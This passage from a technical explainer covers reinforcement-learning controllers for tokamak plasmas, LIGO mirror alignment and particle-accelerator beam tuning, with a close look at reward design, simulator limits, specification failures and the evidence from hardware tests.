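The conventional vertical stabiliser could also stay on to catch sudden drifts while a learned policy takes over shape control. *Demonstration of tokamak vertical stability control based on non-inductive Faraday-effect polarimetry measurements* (Benedett, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different sensor for vertical stabilisation, describes a DIII-D stabiliser that counteracts only fast vertical motion and leaves the plasma's absolute position to a separate shape controller.

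Subbotin and colleagues left the stabiliser on in their proof-of-concept discharge. In the next discharge, the policy had control for three seconds, three times the length of a training episode. The team switched the stabiliser off after the first second, and control did not get worse. Adding one risk at a time is a modest form of safe exploration by the experimenters, even though the policy itself was no longer exploring.

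### Vertical control on EXL-50U

EXL-50U is a spherical tokamak, whose plasma is shaped more like a cored apple than a ring. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 recent discharges disrupted, and that loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions. They trained a policy to control the plasma's vertical position, which the DIII-D team had at first left to the conventional stabiliser.

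The team rebuilt past discharges in a simulator that treats the plasma as a rigid body carrying a current and calculates how that current interacts with the coils and the vessel. Every 10 milliseconds, the simulator switches to a new set of equations, computed from measurements of the original discharge at that moment. To check the simulator, the team ran the machine's existing controller in it and compared the results with the real discharges. They matched well only after the team added noise and multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma in one of the two discharges made large excursions or escaped control, unlike the real plasma. Reproducing a past discharge after such adjustments is weaker evidence for the simulator's accuracy than predicting a new one.

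The reward at each step is the reduction in the plasma's distance from the midplane, where Z is its height:

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

If these rewards are simply added up, everything in the middle cancels and the total is the starting distance minus the final distance. A plasma that starts 2 cm off and ends 1 cm off earns the same total whether it moved smoothly or swung out to 4 cm on the way. Discounting changes this:

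$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} r_t = |Z_0| - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}|Z_t| - \gamma^{T-1}|Z_T|$$

The middle term penalises distance from the midplane throughout the episode, but its weight is only 1 − γ, or 1% if γ is 0.99. The agent's incentive to stay near the midplane before the episode ends therefore comes entirely from discounting. An episode ends if the plasma gets 5 cm from the midplane. Without discounting, that ending gives the lowest possible total reward, so the agent cannot gain by ending the episode early. The program converts the policy's output to a voltage with hard limits of −180 and 180 volts.

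Xing and colleagues compared the policy with two conventional controllers. A PID controller, the standard industrial type, responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. A linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, uses a simplified model to find the best compromise between position error and voltage. In the simulated test, each controller had to raise the plasma by 5 cm, hold it there and bring it back within a quarter of a second. The team had designed the LQR and trained the policy on one discharge and tested them on another. The error score below gives more weight to errors that occur later in the test:

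| Controller (simulation) | Error score | Typical voltage |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Reinforcement learning with integral term | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The integral term, which PID already includes, is the running total of past errors. The learned policy's only input was the plasma's position, so it always responded to a given position with the same voltage. If the real plasma needs slightly more voltage than the simulated one, such a policy can leave it permanently a few millimetres off target. An integral term grows for as long as the offset lasts, changing the voltage until the offset disappears. Without the term, the policy's error score was twice PID's. Adding it cut the policy's score by nearly four-fifths and the LQR's by about nine-tenths, although the policy then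 used more voltage.

On the machine, the policy took over the vertical coils for a set period in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable each time. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the policy. The average error was typically between 1 and 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage in all seven, although the reward does not include voltage. PID always ran first, so changes in the plasma between the two periods may explain part of the difference.

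In one of the seven discharges, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the operators reduced the plasma current. The plasma drifted from the midplane and its oscillations grew during this period, which the seven-discharge comparison leaves out. Xing and colleagues expect that an integral term will not be enough to control the plasma while the current is falling, and suggest more robust controller designs or re-estimating the plasma's response as it changes.

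### The coils that the reward left out

A second EXL-50U team trained a policy for the slower coils, which control the plasma's current and position. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar rigid-plasma model and left the fast vertical coils under PID control. The policy ran for up to 650 milliseconds. Compared with a PID discharge, it reduced the average error in horizontal position from 16 to 5 mm. The average error in current was about the same, but the current fluctuated more.

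The reward was an unweighted average of three quality scores, for current, horizontal position and height, and did not include shape. The policy let the currents in two pairs of shaping coils fall almost to zero. It also relied heavily on one pair of position coils and used another less, which Guo and colleagues warn could reduce vertical stability in more demanding plasmas. This resembles the ohmic-coil problem on TCV, where the agent also met its targets by using the coils in a way nobody had thought to rule out. Training included no hard limits on coil currents or on the plasma's operating range, so the machine needed a fallback PID controller and an interlock.

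### Lost sensors and overloaded coils

Magnetic sensors can fail, and Benedett and colleagues note that the usual kind also drifts during long discharges and degrades under a reactor's heat and radiation. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) prepared a DIII-D policy for sensor failures by disabling each magnetic sensor with 30% probability in each training episode. The program replaced each missing reading with that sensor's average, and the policy received no indication of which readings were real.

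In simulation, this policy had an average shape error of 4.1 cm over 120 shapes when the 33 of 114 sensors unavailable on DIII-D were disabled. A policy trained with exactly those sensors missing had an error of 3.4 cm. Disabling only 10% of sensors in training raised the error to 5.4 cm. Disabling half lowered it to 3.9 cm, but the policy then sometimes lost the X-point.

On the real DIII-D, the policy ran in two discharges with a fixed set of missing sensors, and its shape error was 2.6 to 3.4 cm. In one discharge the X-point was 6.9 cm off, compared with 1.0 and 2.8 cm in two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suspect the cause is a constant offset in the raw sensor readings, which the conventional shape calculation corrects for and the policy does not. They have not yet trained the policy to handle sensors that fail mid-discharge.

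The same policy was trained with a detailed model of DIII-D's power supplies, so its training included their voltage limits. These limits still restrict the policy. In simulation, the X-point error rose from 1.7 cm for an ordinary plasma shape to 8.2 cm for the most difficult one, where the supplies were close to their maximum.

Limits on voltage do not necessarily protect the coils. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak* (Wang and Wang, 2025) penalised abrupt changes in voltage during training. In a test on EAST, a superconducting tokamak in Hefei, the policy had been in control for 2.06 seconds when the current in one coil passed 12.5 kiloamperes and the protection system ended the discharge. Neither the policy's inputs nor its reward included the coil currents. A superconducting coil has almost no resistance, so even a small, steady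 voltage can keep raising its current. *Praxist* (2026) sets hard limits on the size and rate of change of voltage corrections in a simulated tokamak, but these would not rule out such a rise either.

Wang and Wang responded by rescaling the policy's input signal for the magnetic field error at the X-point and filtering out its slowly changing part, so that a lasting error would no longer produce a lasting voltage. This is roughly the opposite of the integral term on EXL-50U, and it has the opposite drawback, that lasting errors can go uncorrected. With this change, one discharge ran to its end, but the field error at the X-point was more than three times as large as before. Wang and Wang call the change provisional.

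## Mirror control at the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory

On the tokamaks, designers cared mainly about where the plasma was, and the controller's effort mattered only when it strained the coils, but at LIGO the effort itself is harmful. LIGO is a pair of US observatories that detect gravitational waves, ripples in space that spread out from colliding black holes and neutron stars. Each observatory has two arms four kilometres long, in which laser light bounces between 40-kilogram mirrors. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other, but even the strongest signals move the mirrors by only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Tides and ground vibrations are roughly 13 orders of magnitude larger.

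In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), Buchli, Tracey and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to control one of the ways the mirrors tilt, then ran it at the observatory in Livingston, Louisiana. The team came from Google DeepMind, Caltech and Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute and included several people from the TCV project. *First demonstration of neural sensing and control* (2023) had already applied reinforcement learning to mirror alignment at GEO 600, a smaller detector in Germany, but mainly to improve the contrast of the interference pattern.

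### When steadying a mirror makes noise

Each mirror hangs from a chain of pendulums, which filter out most ground motion above 10 Hz (ten cycles a second). Below about 3 Hz they filter too little, so electromagnets have to counteract the sway. About 300 kilowatts of laser light circulate in each arm, and the pressure of that light makes the mirrors harder to control. It destabilizes one tilting motion, which LIGO's engineers call common hard pitch, so the tilt would grow without active control.

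The controller's sensor measures tilt well at low frequencies, but between 10 and 30 Hz its noise is orders of magnitude larger than the tilt. A controller that responds to this noise shakes the mirror. In a LIGO news release (2025), Christopher Wipf, a Caltech member of the team, compares the effect to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room. The added noise covers the frequencies where astronomers would look for mergers of heavier black holes and early signs of neutron-star collisions.

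Turning the controller down reduces the noise it adds but lets the mirrors sway further, and turning it down too far makes them unstable. Conventional linear controllers also face a mathematical limit called the waterbed effect, in which suppressing a disturbance at some frequencies amplifies it at others.

An obvious reward would be minus the average pointing error, much like the temperature reward for the shower. To see why that fails, suppose the laser spot is a distance y from the axis about which the mirror turns. A small tilt θ then changes the apparent length of the arm by

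$$\Delta L = y\,\theta$$

A slow change in length matters little because another control system compensates for it. A fast change looks like a gravitational wave. Take two imaginary controllers, with the spot 1 mm off the axis in both cases:

| Controller | Slow sway, below 3 Hz | Fast shaking, 10–30 Hz | Average pointing error | Fast change in arm length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ radians | 10⁻¹⁷ radians | 10⁻⁷ radians | 10⁻²⁰ m |
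| B | 10⁻⁷ radians | 10⁻¹⁴ radians | 10⁻⁷ radians | 10⁻¹⁷ m |

The root-mean-square pointing errors of controllers A and B differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion, but B's noise is a hundred times larger than the loudest signals. If B reduced the slow sway by 1%, it would score higher than A under this reward.

Slow sway still matters somewhat, because it moves the laser spot and so increases y. But errors in other alignment systems amount to about 250 nanoradians, so reducing the sway far below that level brings little benefit. Buchli and colleagues therefore asked for slow sway under 250 nanoradians and for control noise between 10 and 30 Hz of no more than a tenth of the limit set by quantum fluctuations in the laser light.

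### A reward for each band of frequencies

They call their method Deep Loop Shaping, after the engineering term for choosing how a feedback loop responds at different frequencies. The reward starts with filters, calculations that keep one frequency band of a signal and remove the rest. The best-performing policy trained with four:

| Signal | Band | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing error | Below 3 Hz | Keep the mirrors stable |
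| Control signal | 8–20 Hz | Limit noise in the observing band |
| Control signal | 20–30 Hz | The same, with a stricter limit |
| Control signal | 30–130 Hz | Limit noise at higher frequencies |

Three of the four measure the controller's commands rather than the mirrors' motion, because sensor noise hides that motion in the observing band. The suspension makes the mirrors respond predictably to the commands, so reducing noise in the commands also reduces the mirrors' motion.

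The filters have to be very selective because the slow corrections that keep the mirrors stable are much larger than the fast noise. If even a small part of these corrections leaked through, the reward would penalise them. The team wanted each observing-band filter to reduce signals outside its band by a factor of about a million.

At every step, the training program takes the absolute value v of each filter's output. Since that output depends on recent inputs as well as the present one, the agent gets feedback on frequencies without waiting for the episode to end. The program then scores v against *good* and *bad* reference levels, as on TCV but with a slightly different formula:

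$$c = \frac{1}{1+19^{x}}, \qquad x = \frac{2v-\text{good}-\text{bad}}{\text{bad}-\text{good}}$$

An output equal to *good* gives x = −1 and a score of 0.95, while one equal to *bad* gives x = 1 and a score of 0.05. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign reversed, which would swap these scores.)

Finally, the program multiplies the scores together, whereas the TCV team combined theirs with SmoothMax. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give a reward of 0.07, although their average is 0.7. Unlike SmoothMax, a product rises whenever any one score rises. But when one score is close to zero, progress on the others can have little effect on the reward, as it can with SmoothMax.

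The fourth filter was added in response to a specification failure. When the reward included only the pointing and observing-band scores, some policies did very well on both but put extra control energy into higher frequencies, which the reward ignored. Most of the signals LIGO can currently detect lie between 30 and 2,000 Hz, so such a policy could have improved the observatory's weakest band while making its best one worse.

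### Training on a model of one loop

The simulator models the mirrors, suspensions and light as a single linear system that takes a command as input and outputs a pointing error. To build it, the team added random noise to the real actuators while the existing controller kept the mirrors stable, and measured the response. Stronger noise gives a more precise measurement but can knock the laser light out of resonance in the arms, and recovery takes 30 to 90 minutes. The measurements also use up observing time. Even collecting data for a simulator can therefore require careful exploration on the real machine.

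An accurate measurement also goes out of date. The laser heats the mirrors and changes their curvature over several hours, which shifts the frequency of the unstable motion. To handle this shift, the team used domain randomisation, drawing the frequency for each episode from a range of 80% to 120% of its measured value. They also varied the noise strength by up to a factor of five.

An episode lasted 1,024 simulated seconds, or 262,144 actions, unless the pointing error became too large and ended it early. As on TCV, ending an episode early never increased the total reward. The policy chose its actions from the last second of errors and its own past commands. Its final layer limited its output to 2,700 counts (the arbitrary units of LIGO's control system) in either direction. Training took one to two days on a machine with a few graphics processors, according to *Deep Loop Shaping*, a talk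 by team member Andric (2025).

### Before the policy took over

Engineers can calculate how far a linear system can change before a linear controller loses stability. Buchli and colleagues had no such calculation for their neural network, so they tested it in simulation under harsher conditions than in training. They raised the ground noise to up to ten times its normal level, added sudden jolts and short bursts of vibration, and delayed the policy's actions by up to 50 steps, about a fifth of a second. They also checked the control noise and inspected its spectrum by eye.

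The team first tried the method on part of a 40-metre prototype at Caltech, where a failure would do little harm. Andric also lists rougher tests but doesn't say where the team did them. These included switching sensors off and on, banging on the vacuum chamber, and running the old and new controllers at the same time.

The software needed its own safeguards because it would run inside the observatory's real-time control system, where a crash or a late output could interrupt control. The team wrote a program that translated the network into simple C code with fixed memory use and a predictable running time. As on TCV, they switched off random exploration and did no further training on the machine.

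At Livingston, the old controller and the policy both received the sensor signal, and either could drive the mirrors. Control passed from the old controller to the policy and back again. Buchli and colleagues describe no automatic system for returning control to the old controller if the policy performed badly. Andric acknowledges that a badly trained controller could make the mirrors oscillate, and points out that LIGO limits the output of any controller. These limits help protect the optics, but a command within them can still ruin a measurement.

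### Quieter commands and larger errors

The policy had sole control of common hard pitch during each test. The table gives root-mean-square values from two runs in 2024, with the old controller's figures taken from just before each one:

| Run | Controller | Pointing error | Control signal, 10–30 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, 55 minutes | Old | 11.3 counts | 0.68 counts |
| August, 55 minutes | Policy | 33.5 counts | 0.16 counts |
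| December, 12.5 minutes | Old | 11.3 counts | 0.79 counts |
| December, 12.5 minutes | Policy | 33 counts | 0.025 counts |

The December policy reduced control noise in the observing band by a factor of about 32, and by up to 100 in narrower bands. This met the team's goal of staying ten times below the quantum limit. The pointing error nearly tripled to about 80 nanoradians (at roughly 2.5 nanoradians per count), but stayed well within the 250 allowed. A reward based on pointing error alone would have ranked the old controller above both policies.

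The 30- to 100-fold reduction in mirror motion reported in LIGO's release applies only to the motion that the controller causes in this band. That result came from a run of less than a quarter of an hour, although the release also mentions an hour of testing and GeekWire attributed the improvement to an hour of data. The policy that ran for nearly an hour reduced the noise only about fourfold. DeepMind's announcement, *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth* (Tracey and Buchli, 2025), claims stability "over prolonged periods", which is generous for runs this short.

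Part of the improvement between August and December may have come from loosening the pointing requirement in the reward. The August reward set *good* and *bad* pointing errors at 2 and 30 counts, and the December reward set them at 20 and 300. With the noise at its lowest training level, an error of 33 counts scored 0.03 under the August reward and 0.94 under the December reward. Reducing that error to 11 counts would have raised the December score by only 0.02, so the agent had little incentive to use more control effort for better pointing. But the December policy also used a different network and twice as much history, and the team did not test these changes separately.

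The comparison with the old controller is also imperfect because LIGO's engineers tune their controllers for reliability rather than the lowest possible noise. The observatory has to keep running through storms and distant earthquakes, whereas the policy was tested for minutes in ordinary conditions. Buchli and colleagues used an optimisation program to design a series of linear controllers in simulation, to see how much better a linear controller could do. The December policy outperformed those that used a similar length of history, even though the linear designs had a second controller to help stabilise the mirrors. The optimised controllers also reacted much more violently to a burst of vibration. However, one of the design constraints was stricter than necessary, so a better linear controller may exist.

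Above 0.1 Hz, the real mirrors behaved much as the simulator had predicted. Below that, the December policy left more error than expected. At these lower frequencies, LIGO controls the mirrors partly through the upper stages of the suspension, which the simulator does not model.

The reward also did not specify how steady the remaining noise should be. In the August run, the policy's output above about 5 Hz contained more brief fluctuations than the old controller's. Searches for black-hole mergers work best when background noise is steady, since bursts can cause false alarms. Buchli and colleagues judge that these fluctuations are currently too weak to outweigh the benefit of lower noise, but they could matter once other improvements make the detector more sensitive.

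### Beyond one loop

Common hard pitch is one of four similar control loops, and LIGO has around a hundred motions to control. Buchli and colleagues calculated how much noise this loop would contribute to LIGO's measurements, but they did not show that the observatory as a whole became more sensitive. Andric lists that demonstration, the other three loops and daily operation as future work. Tracey and Buchli estimate that the method could help astronomers detect hundreds more events a year if it worked on all the mirror loops.

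The follow-up in 2026 has so far consisted of talks about the 2024 tests. *Instrument development* (Andrić, 2026) repeats those results and proposes making the method more robust in noisy conditions and trying it on Virgo, a detector in Italy. Buchli's invited physics talk, *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, also reports only the Livingston result.

When the paper came out, the team was planning runs of days or weeks. Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist on the project, called it a legitimate question whether the policy would misbehave after a year, according to GeekWire. He said the same worry applies to LIGO's conventional controllers, which the staff monitor for this reason, and that the team would develop ways to exclude data affected by either kind of controller. LIGO already records the policy's commands alongside its other data, so analysts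 can check whether an apparent black-hole merger coincided with something the controller did.

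## Beam focusing at the ARES electron accelerator

At ARES, a research accelerator in Hamburg, a policy sets up the beam by adjusting five magnets, waiting ten to twenty seconds for a new measurement, and repeating this until the beam has the desired properties. The tokamak and LIGO policies, by contrast, had to act many times a second for as long as they were in control. Operators still do most such tuning by hand, which takes more than 2,000 hours a year at some facilities, according to Kaiser (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable Simulations for Autonomous Tuning and Control*.

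ARES belongs to the German research centre DESY and accelerates electrons to energies of up to 154 MeV. Near the end of the machine, the beam passes through three quadrupole magnets, which focus it, and two steering magnets, which bend it. It then hits a screen, where a camera photographs the spot. The operator chooses a position and size for the spot, and a person or an algorithm has to find the magnet settings that produce them. This is difficult because a quadrupole that squeezes the beam horizontally spreads it vertically, and also steers the beam if it enters off-centre.

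Kaiser, Stein and Eichler trained a policy for this task in *Learning-based Optimisation of Particle Accelerators Under Partial Observability Without Real-World Training* (2022). Kaiser, Xu and colleagues then compared it with other methods in *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (2024).

### Rewarding improvement

The policy receives 13 numbers: the spot's measured position and size in both directions, the four target values and the five magnet settings. It does not receive the properties of the incoming beam or the magnets' misalignments, which are hard to measure.

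Each action changes each magnet setting by at most a tenth of the magnet's working maximum. Kaiser reports that policies that chose the settings directly worked in simulation but not on the machine. One reason is hysteresis, in which a magnet's iron core keeps some magnetisation, so the same current can produce different fields at different times. A policy that chooses changes can keep correcting until the spot is right. The settings are then the running total of its past actions, which serves the same purpose as the integral term on EXL-50U.

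The reward is based on the logarithm of the error:

$$O_t=\ln\left(\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\lvert b_i-b_i'\rvert\right),\qquad r_t=\begin{cases}O_{t-1}-O_t & \text{if the error fell}\\ 2\,(O_{t-1}-O_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here b_i are the four measured beam values, b_i′ are their targets, and the weights w_i make errors in size count twice as much as errors in position. Halving the error gives a reward of ln 2, or 0.69, whether the error falls from 1,000 to 500 µm or from 40 to 20 µm. If the reward were the reduction in millimetres, the first improvement would give 0.5 and the second 0.02. Kaiser found that policies trained without the logarithm came close to the target but stopped before reaching it.

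To see how rewarding improvement differs from rewarding the current state, take three imaginary runs that start with an error of 800 µm and end at 100 µm:

| Error after each step (µm) | Minus the error in mm, summed | Improvement, summed | With worsening doubled | Doubled and discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 → 100 → 100 → 100 | −0.3 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 800 → 400 → 200 → 100 | −0.7 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.28 |
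| 800 → 1,600 → 400 → 100 | −2.1 | 2.08 | 1.39 | −0.20 |

A reward based on the current state penalizes the agent for every step it spends away from the target. A plain reward for improvement gives all three runs the same total, like the undiscounted reward on EXL-50U, so the agent could make the beam much worse on the way and still recover all the reward it lost. Kaiser doubled the penalty for worsening to discourage such detours, and found that this also sped up training.

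The last column uses Kaiser's discount factor of 0.55, which is very low and favours the quick run. Discounting puts a weight of 1 − γ, here 45%, on the error at each step, so in practice this reward is much like a reward for the current state.

The logarithm also has a drawback. It gives the same reward for going from 4 to 2 µm as for going from 1,000 to 500 µm, although the real screen is only accurate to about 20 µm. In simulation, the agent can therefore collect reward for precision that nobody at ARES could measure.

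### Three years of beam time in 14 hours

Training took six million steps, which would have required about three years of continuous beam time on the real machine, with the agent deliberately trying bad settings. In *Reinforcement learning for particle accelerators*, Santamaria Garcia, Eichler and colleagues (2025) recommend training on a real accelerator only if it is a low-energy electron machine or has excellent interlocks. One of the later cases did train on a live cyclotron, but the number of steps ruled this out at ARES.

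The team used Cheetah, a fast simulator that Stein, Kaiser and colleagues introduced in *Accelerating Linear Beam Dynamics Simulations for Machine Learning Applications*. Cheetah represents each magnet or stretch of empty pipe as a matrix that converts the incoming beam's properties into the outgoing ones. It can multiply neighbouring matrices together beforehand, so a row of magnets takes a single calculation. This gives up some accuracy for speed. Kaiser's training runs took about 14 hours each, compared with an estimated two weeks on a conventional simulator.

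Domain randomisation had to cover the conditions the policy could not observe. For every episode, the program drew a new incoming beam, with an energy between 80 and 160 MeV, a position up to 1 mm off-centre in each direction and a size between 10 and 500 µm. It also misaligned the quadrupoles and the screen by up to 0.5 mm. The team made these ranges wider than its estimates for the real machine. The team still needed many attempts, and some earlier policies that did well in simulation did not work at all on ARES.

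### The comparison with other optimisers

Kaiser and colleagues mainly compared the policy with Bayesian optimisation, which many accelerator groups already use. This method fits a statistical model to the measurements so far, estimates how uncertain the model is about untried settings, and picks the next settings by weighing likely improvement against that uncertainty. (A later case adds safety limits to it.) The optimiser started from scratch on each task, whereas the policy had already trained for six million steps.

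They also tested three simpler methods. Random search tries settings blindly. Nelder–Mead keeps a small set of trial settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one. Extremum seeking wiggles every magnet slightly and drifts in whichever direction helps. The error in the table is the unweighted average over the four beam values:

| Method | Median final error | Trials that got within 40 µm | Median steps to get there |
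|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulation, 300 trials* | | | |
| Random search | 460 µm | 0% | – |
| Nelder–Mead | 270 µm | 1% | 56 |
| Extremum seeking | 81 µm | 17% | 121 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 45 µm | 43% | 40 |
| Learned policy | 4 µm | 92% | 7 |
| *ARES, 22 trials* | | | |
| Bayesian optimisation | 44 µm | 45% | 45 |
| Learned policy | 24 µm | 55% | 12 |

The policy was still faster than Bayesian optimisation on the real machine, but it lost most of its advantage in accuracy. In simulation, it ended closer to the target in 96% of trials. On ARES it did so in 13 of 22, and if the two methods were equally accurate, a result at least that good would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The screen explains part of the drop, because it isn't accurate enough to show an error of 4 µm. The comparison also depends on the threshold for success. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser,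 Eichler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, counted a trial as successful only if it ended within 20 µm of the target. By that standard, the policy succeeded in 41% of the machine trials and Bayesian optimisation in 10%.

The test conditions helped Bayesian optimisation somewhat. It had 75 steps per trial on the machine, compared with 50 for the policy. The team also centred the beam in the quadrupoles before each measurement shift, because otherwise the first change of focus could push the beam spot out of the camera's view.

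The objective also failed when the beam spot was outside the camera's view. The program still computed a position and size from the image, and these meaningless numbers sometimes matched the target well, so Bayesian optimisation moved towards settings where the beam was invisible but the score was good. This is a specification failure in a method that involves no reinforcement learning. The team added 10 to the score when the camera could find the beam and subtracted 10 when it couldn't. The optimiser then stopped favouring those settings, but it still had to search until the beam reappeared by chance. The reinforcement learning policy usually recovered within a few steps, presumably because the magnet settings alone roughly indicate where the beam has gone.

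### Where the policy lost

Bayesian optimisation did better in nine of the machine trials. It also takes much less work to set up, needs no fast simulator, and still works if someone rearranges the magnets. The policy relies on the control system converting currents to magnet strengths correctly, which requires the right beam energy. If that calibration is far off, the policy may do badly or fail, while an optimiser that learns during the run is hardly affected.

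The comparison would also be closer if Bayesian optimisation started with measurements from an earlier task. When Kaiser and colleagues gave it 100 measurements from a similar task, it converged faster, and with measurements from the identical task it could converge in a single step. But on a drifting machine, old data may not match the new task closely enough.

In rare cases, the policy began to switch the magnet settings back and forth, making the beam oscillate around the target. Kaiser and colleagues saw this in policies trained from different random starting points and did not find the cause. The reward may have made it more likely, since it does not penalise changes to the magnet settings. A beam that jumps from 50 µm on one side of the target to 50 µm on the other has the same error before and after, so the reward for each jump is zero.

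Experienced operators were more accurate than the policies but slower. Kaiser reports that on a single task, two operators reached a median error of 39 µm, while three policies reached 60 µm. The operators took 18 minutes on average and the policies 1.1 minutes. Much of the operators' time went to final fine adjustments, and for the first five minutes their error was only slightly higher than the policies'. In their 2022 slides, Kaiser and colleagues had described the policies as up to four times faster than experts, so the size of the speed advantage evidently depends on when the task is considered finished. Neither figure is precise, because the comparison involved only one task and two operators.

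The operators corrected either the beam's position or its focus first, adjusted one magnet at a time and ended up using only two of the three quadrupoles, whereas the policies adjusted all five magnets at once.

### Checking a frozen policy

Before using any beam time, a team can test whether a policy is ready to try on the machine by freezing it, so that it neither learns nor explores, and running it in simulation. Santamaria Garcia recommends between 100 and 1,000 episodes from starting conditions that training did not include, along with checks that the policy stays within operational limits. At ARES, these would include checking that the magnet strengths stay within the allowed range and that the beam stays in the camera's view.

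A test with more episodes can find rarer failures. A policy that fails in one of every hundred episodes on average will often get through 100 without failing, but has only a 5% chance of getting through 300. The spread of results matters as well as the average. In the 300 simulated trials at ARES, the median error was 4 µm but the mean was 11 µm, because a few trials went much worse than the rest. The team found no clear reason for these poor results.

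These tests have a blind spot, which is the simulator itself. The 300 trials used new random draws, but from the same ranges as training and with the same physics. Kaiser separately tested three policies that differed only in their random starting point:

| Policy | Median error in simulation | Median error on ARES | ARES trials within 40 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 µm | 28 µm | 66% |
| 2 | 10 µm | 29 µm | 61% |
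| 3 | 6 µm | 51 µm | 45% |

The policy with the lowest median error in simulation had the highest median error on the accelerator. Kaiser calls the differences marginal, but over 200 machine trials, the gap between 45% and 66% is hard to attribute to chance unless the accelerator changed between runs. The simulated test could not identify the best of these three good policies, although such a test can still reject a bad one.

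Some deployment faults are easier to prevent. The ARES team wrote a single program that defines the inputs, actions and reward, and connected it to either Cheetah or the real control system. The policy's side of the software therefore stayed the same when the policy moved to the real accelerator.

### When the machine drifts

An accelerator can also change after a policy has passed its tests. Kaiser and colleagues simulated several such changes over 80 steps, although they had trained the policy only on episodes in which conditions stayed the same. The table gives mean final errors:

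| Simulated change | Learned policy | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 µm | 73 µm |
| Incoming beam jumps halfway through | 18 µm | 350 µm |
| Incoming beam drifts throughout | 80 µm | 250 µm |
| One quadrupole dead from the start | 40 µm | 45 µm |
| One quadrupole dies during the run | 16 µm | 50 µm |

Bayesian optimisation did badly when the beam changed because its model treated old measurements as still valid. Versions that account for time exist, but the team did not test them. The policy responds only to the latest measurement, so it started correcting again. However, its training had covered a wide range of incoming beams, so its recovery is weaker evidence about conditions outside that range.

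Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*, deliberately pushed a policy outside its training range. They simulated the first 12 metres of the LANSCE accelerator at Los Alamos, where 22 quadrupoles keep the beam narrow, and paired a learned policy with bounded extremum seeking as a backup. The backup needs no model of the machine. It updates the strength Q_i of each magnet by

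$$Q_i(t+1)=Q_i(t)+\Delta t\,\sqrt{\alpha\,\omega_i}\;\cos\bigl(\omega_i t\,\Delta t-kV\bigr)$$

where V is the current score, ω_i is a different wiggling frequency for each magnet, Δt is a small time step, and α and k set the strength of the search. While a movement is raising V, the −kV term slows the wiggle, so the magnet travels further in that direction. While V is falling, the wiggle speeds up and the magnet turns back sooner. On average, the settings climb towards a higher score. A cosine never exceeds 1, so no reading, however bad or noisy, can make a magnet move by more than Δt√(αω_i) in one step. This is a hard limit on how fast the settings change, but it does not limit how much beam hits the pipe.

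Extremum seeking is slow with many magnets and can get stuck at a mediocre setting, so the policy normally has control. A supervisor program switches to extremum seeking when the beam's average radius, horizontally or vertically, reaches 70% of the 25.4 mm allowed. (The paper's switching formula uses "or" where the text implies "and". Taken literally, it would leave the policy in control when the beam was too wide in only one direction.) Because the radius is averaged over 12 metres, it can also stay below the threshold while the beam touches the pipe at one point.

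In the test, Saxena and colleagues removed two magnets from the controller's control, made them oscillate, and moved one up to 15 cm out of place. The policy alone kept a reward of about 0.8, out of a possible 1, for roughly 160 steps and then deteriorated. The hybrid stayed well above 0.6 during the worst of the disturbance and returned control to the policy as conditions eased. The test covered only one sequence of disturbances, entirely in simulation. Bounded extremum seeking has run by itself on accelerator hardware, but the hybrid has not, and tests involving LANSCE hardware are future work. The policy's input would be an obstacle because it consists of the beam's size and slope at 4,000 points along the pipe, far more than real instruments provide.

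The supervisor also steps in only when the beam is wide, after control has started to deteriorate. A detector of unfamiliar inputs, which would compare current readings with those from training, could hand over control earlier. At ARES, the detector might need to compare successive readings. If the beam's energy were outside the training range, the spot and the magnet settings could each look normal, and the sign of trouble would be that the spot moved too far or not far enough when a magnet changed.

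## Avoiding plasma instabilities on DIII-D

Magnetic control on DIII-D keeps the plasma in the right place, but the plasma can still become unstable as its pressure rises. No simulator can predict the main instability quickly enough to train an agent, so a team from Princeton University and its partners fitted a neural network to past DIII-D discharges and trained the agent on the network's predictions. The reward came from the same predictions, so an error in the network could mislead the agent about both the effects of its actions and their value.

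### How a plasma tears

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around surfaces nested like the layers of an onion, and heat crosses only slowly from one surface to the next. The safety factor, q, is the number of times a line circles the ring the long way for each turn the short way. On the surface where q = 2, each line joins itself after two long turns and one short one. A tearing instability there can break field lines and reconnect them into separate loops, called magnetic islands, that let heat leak out.

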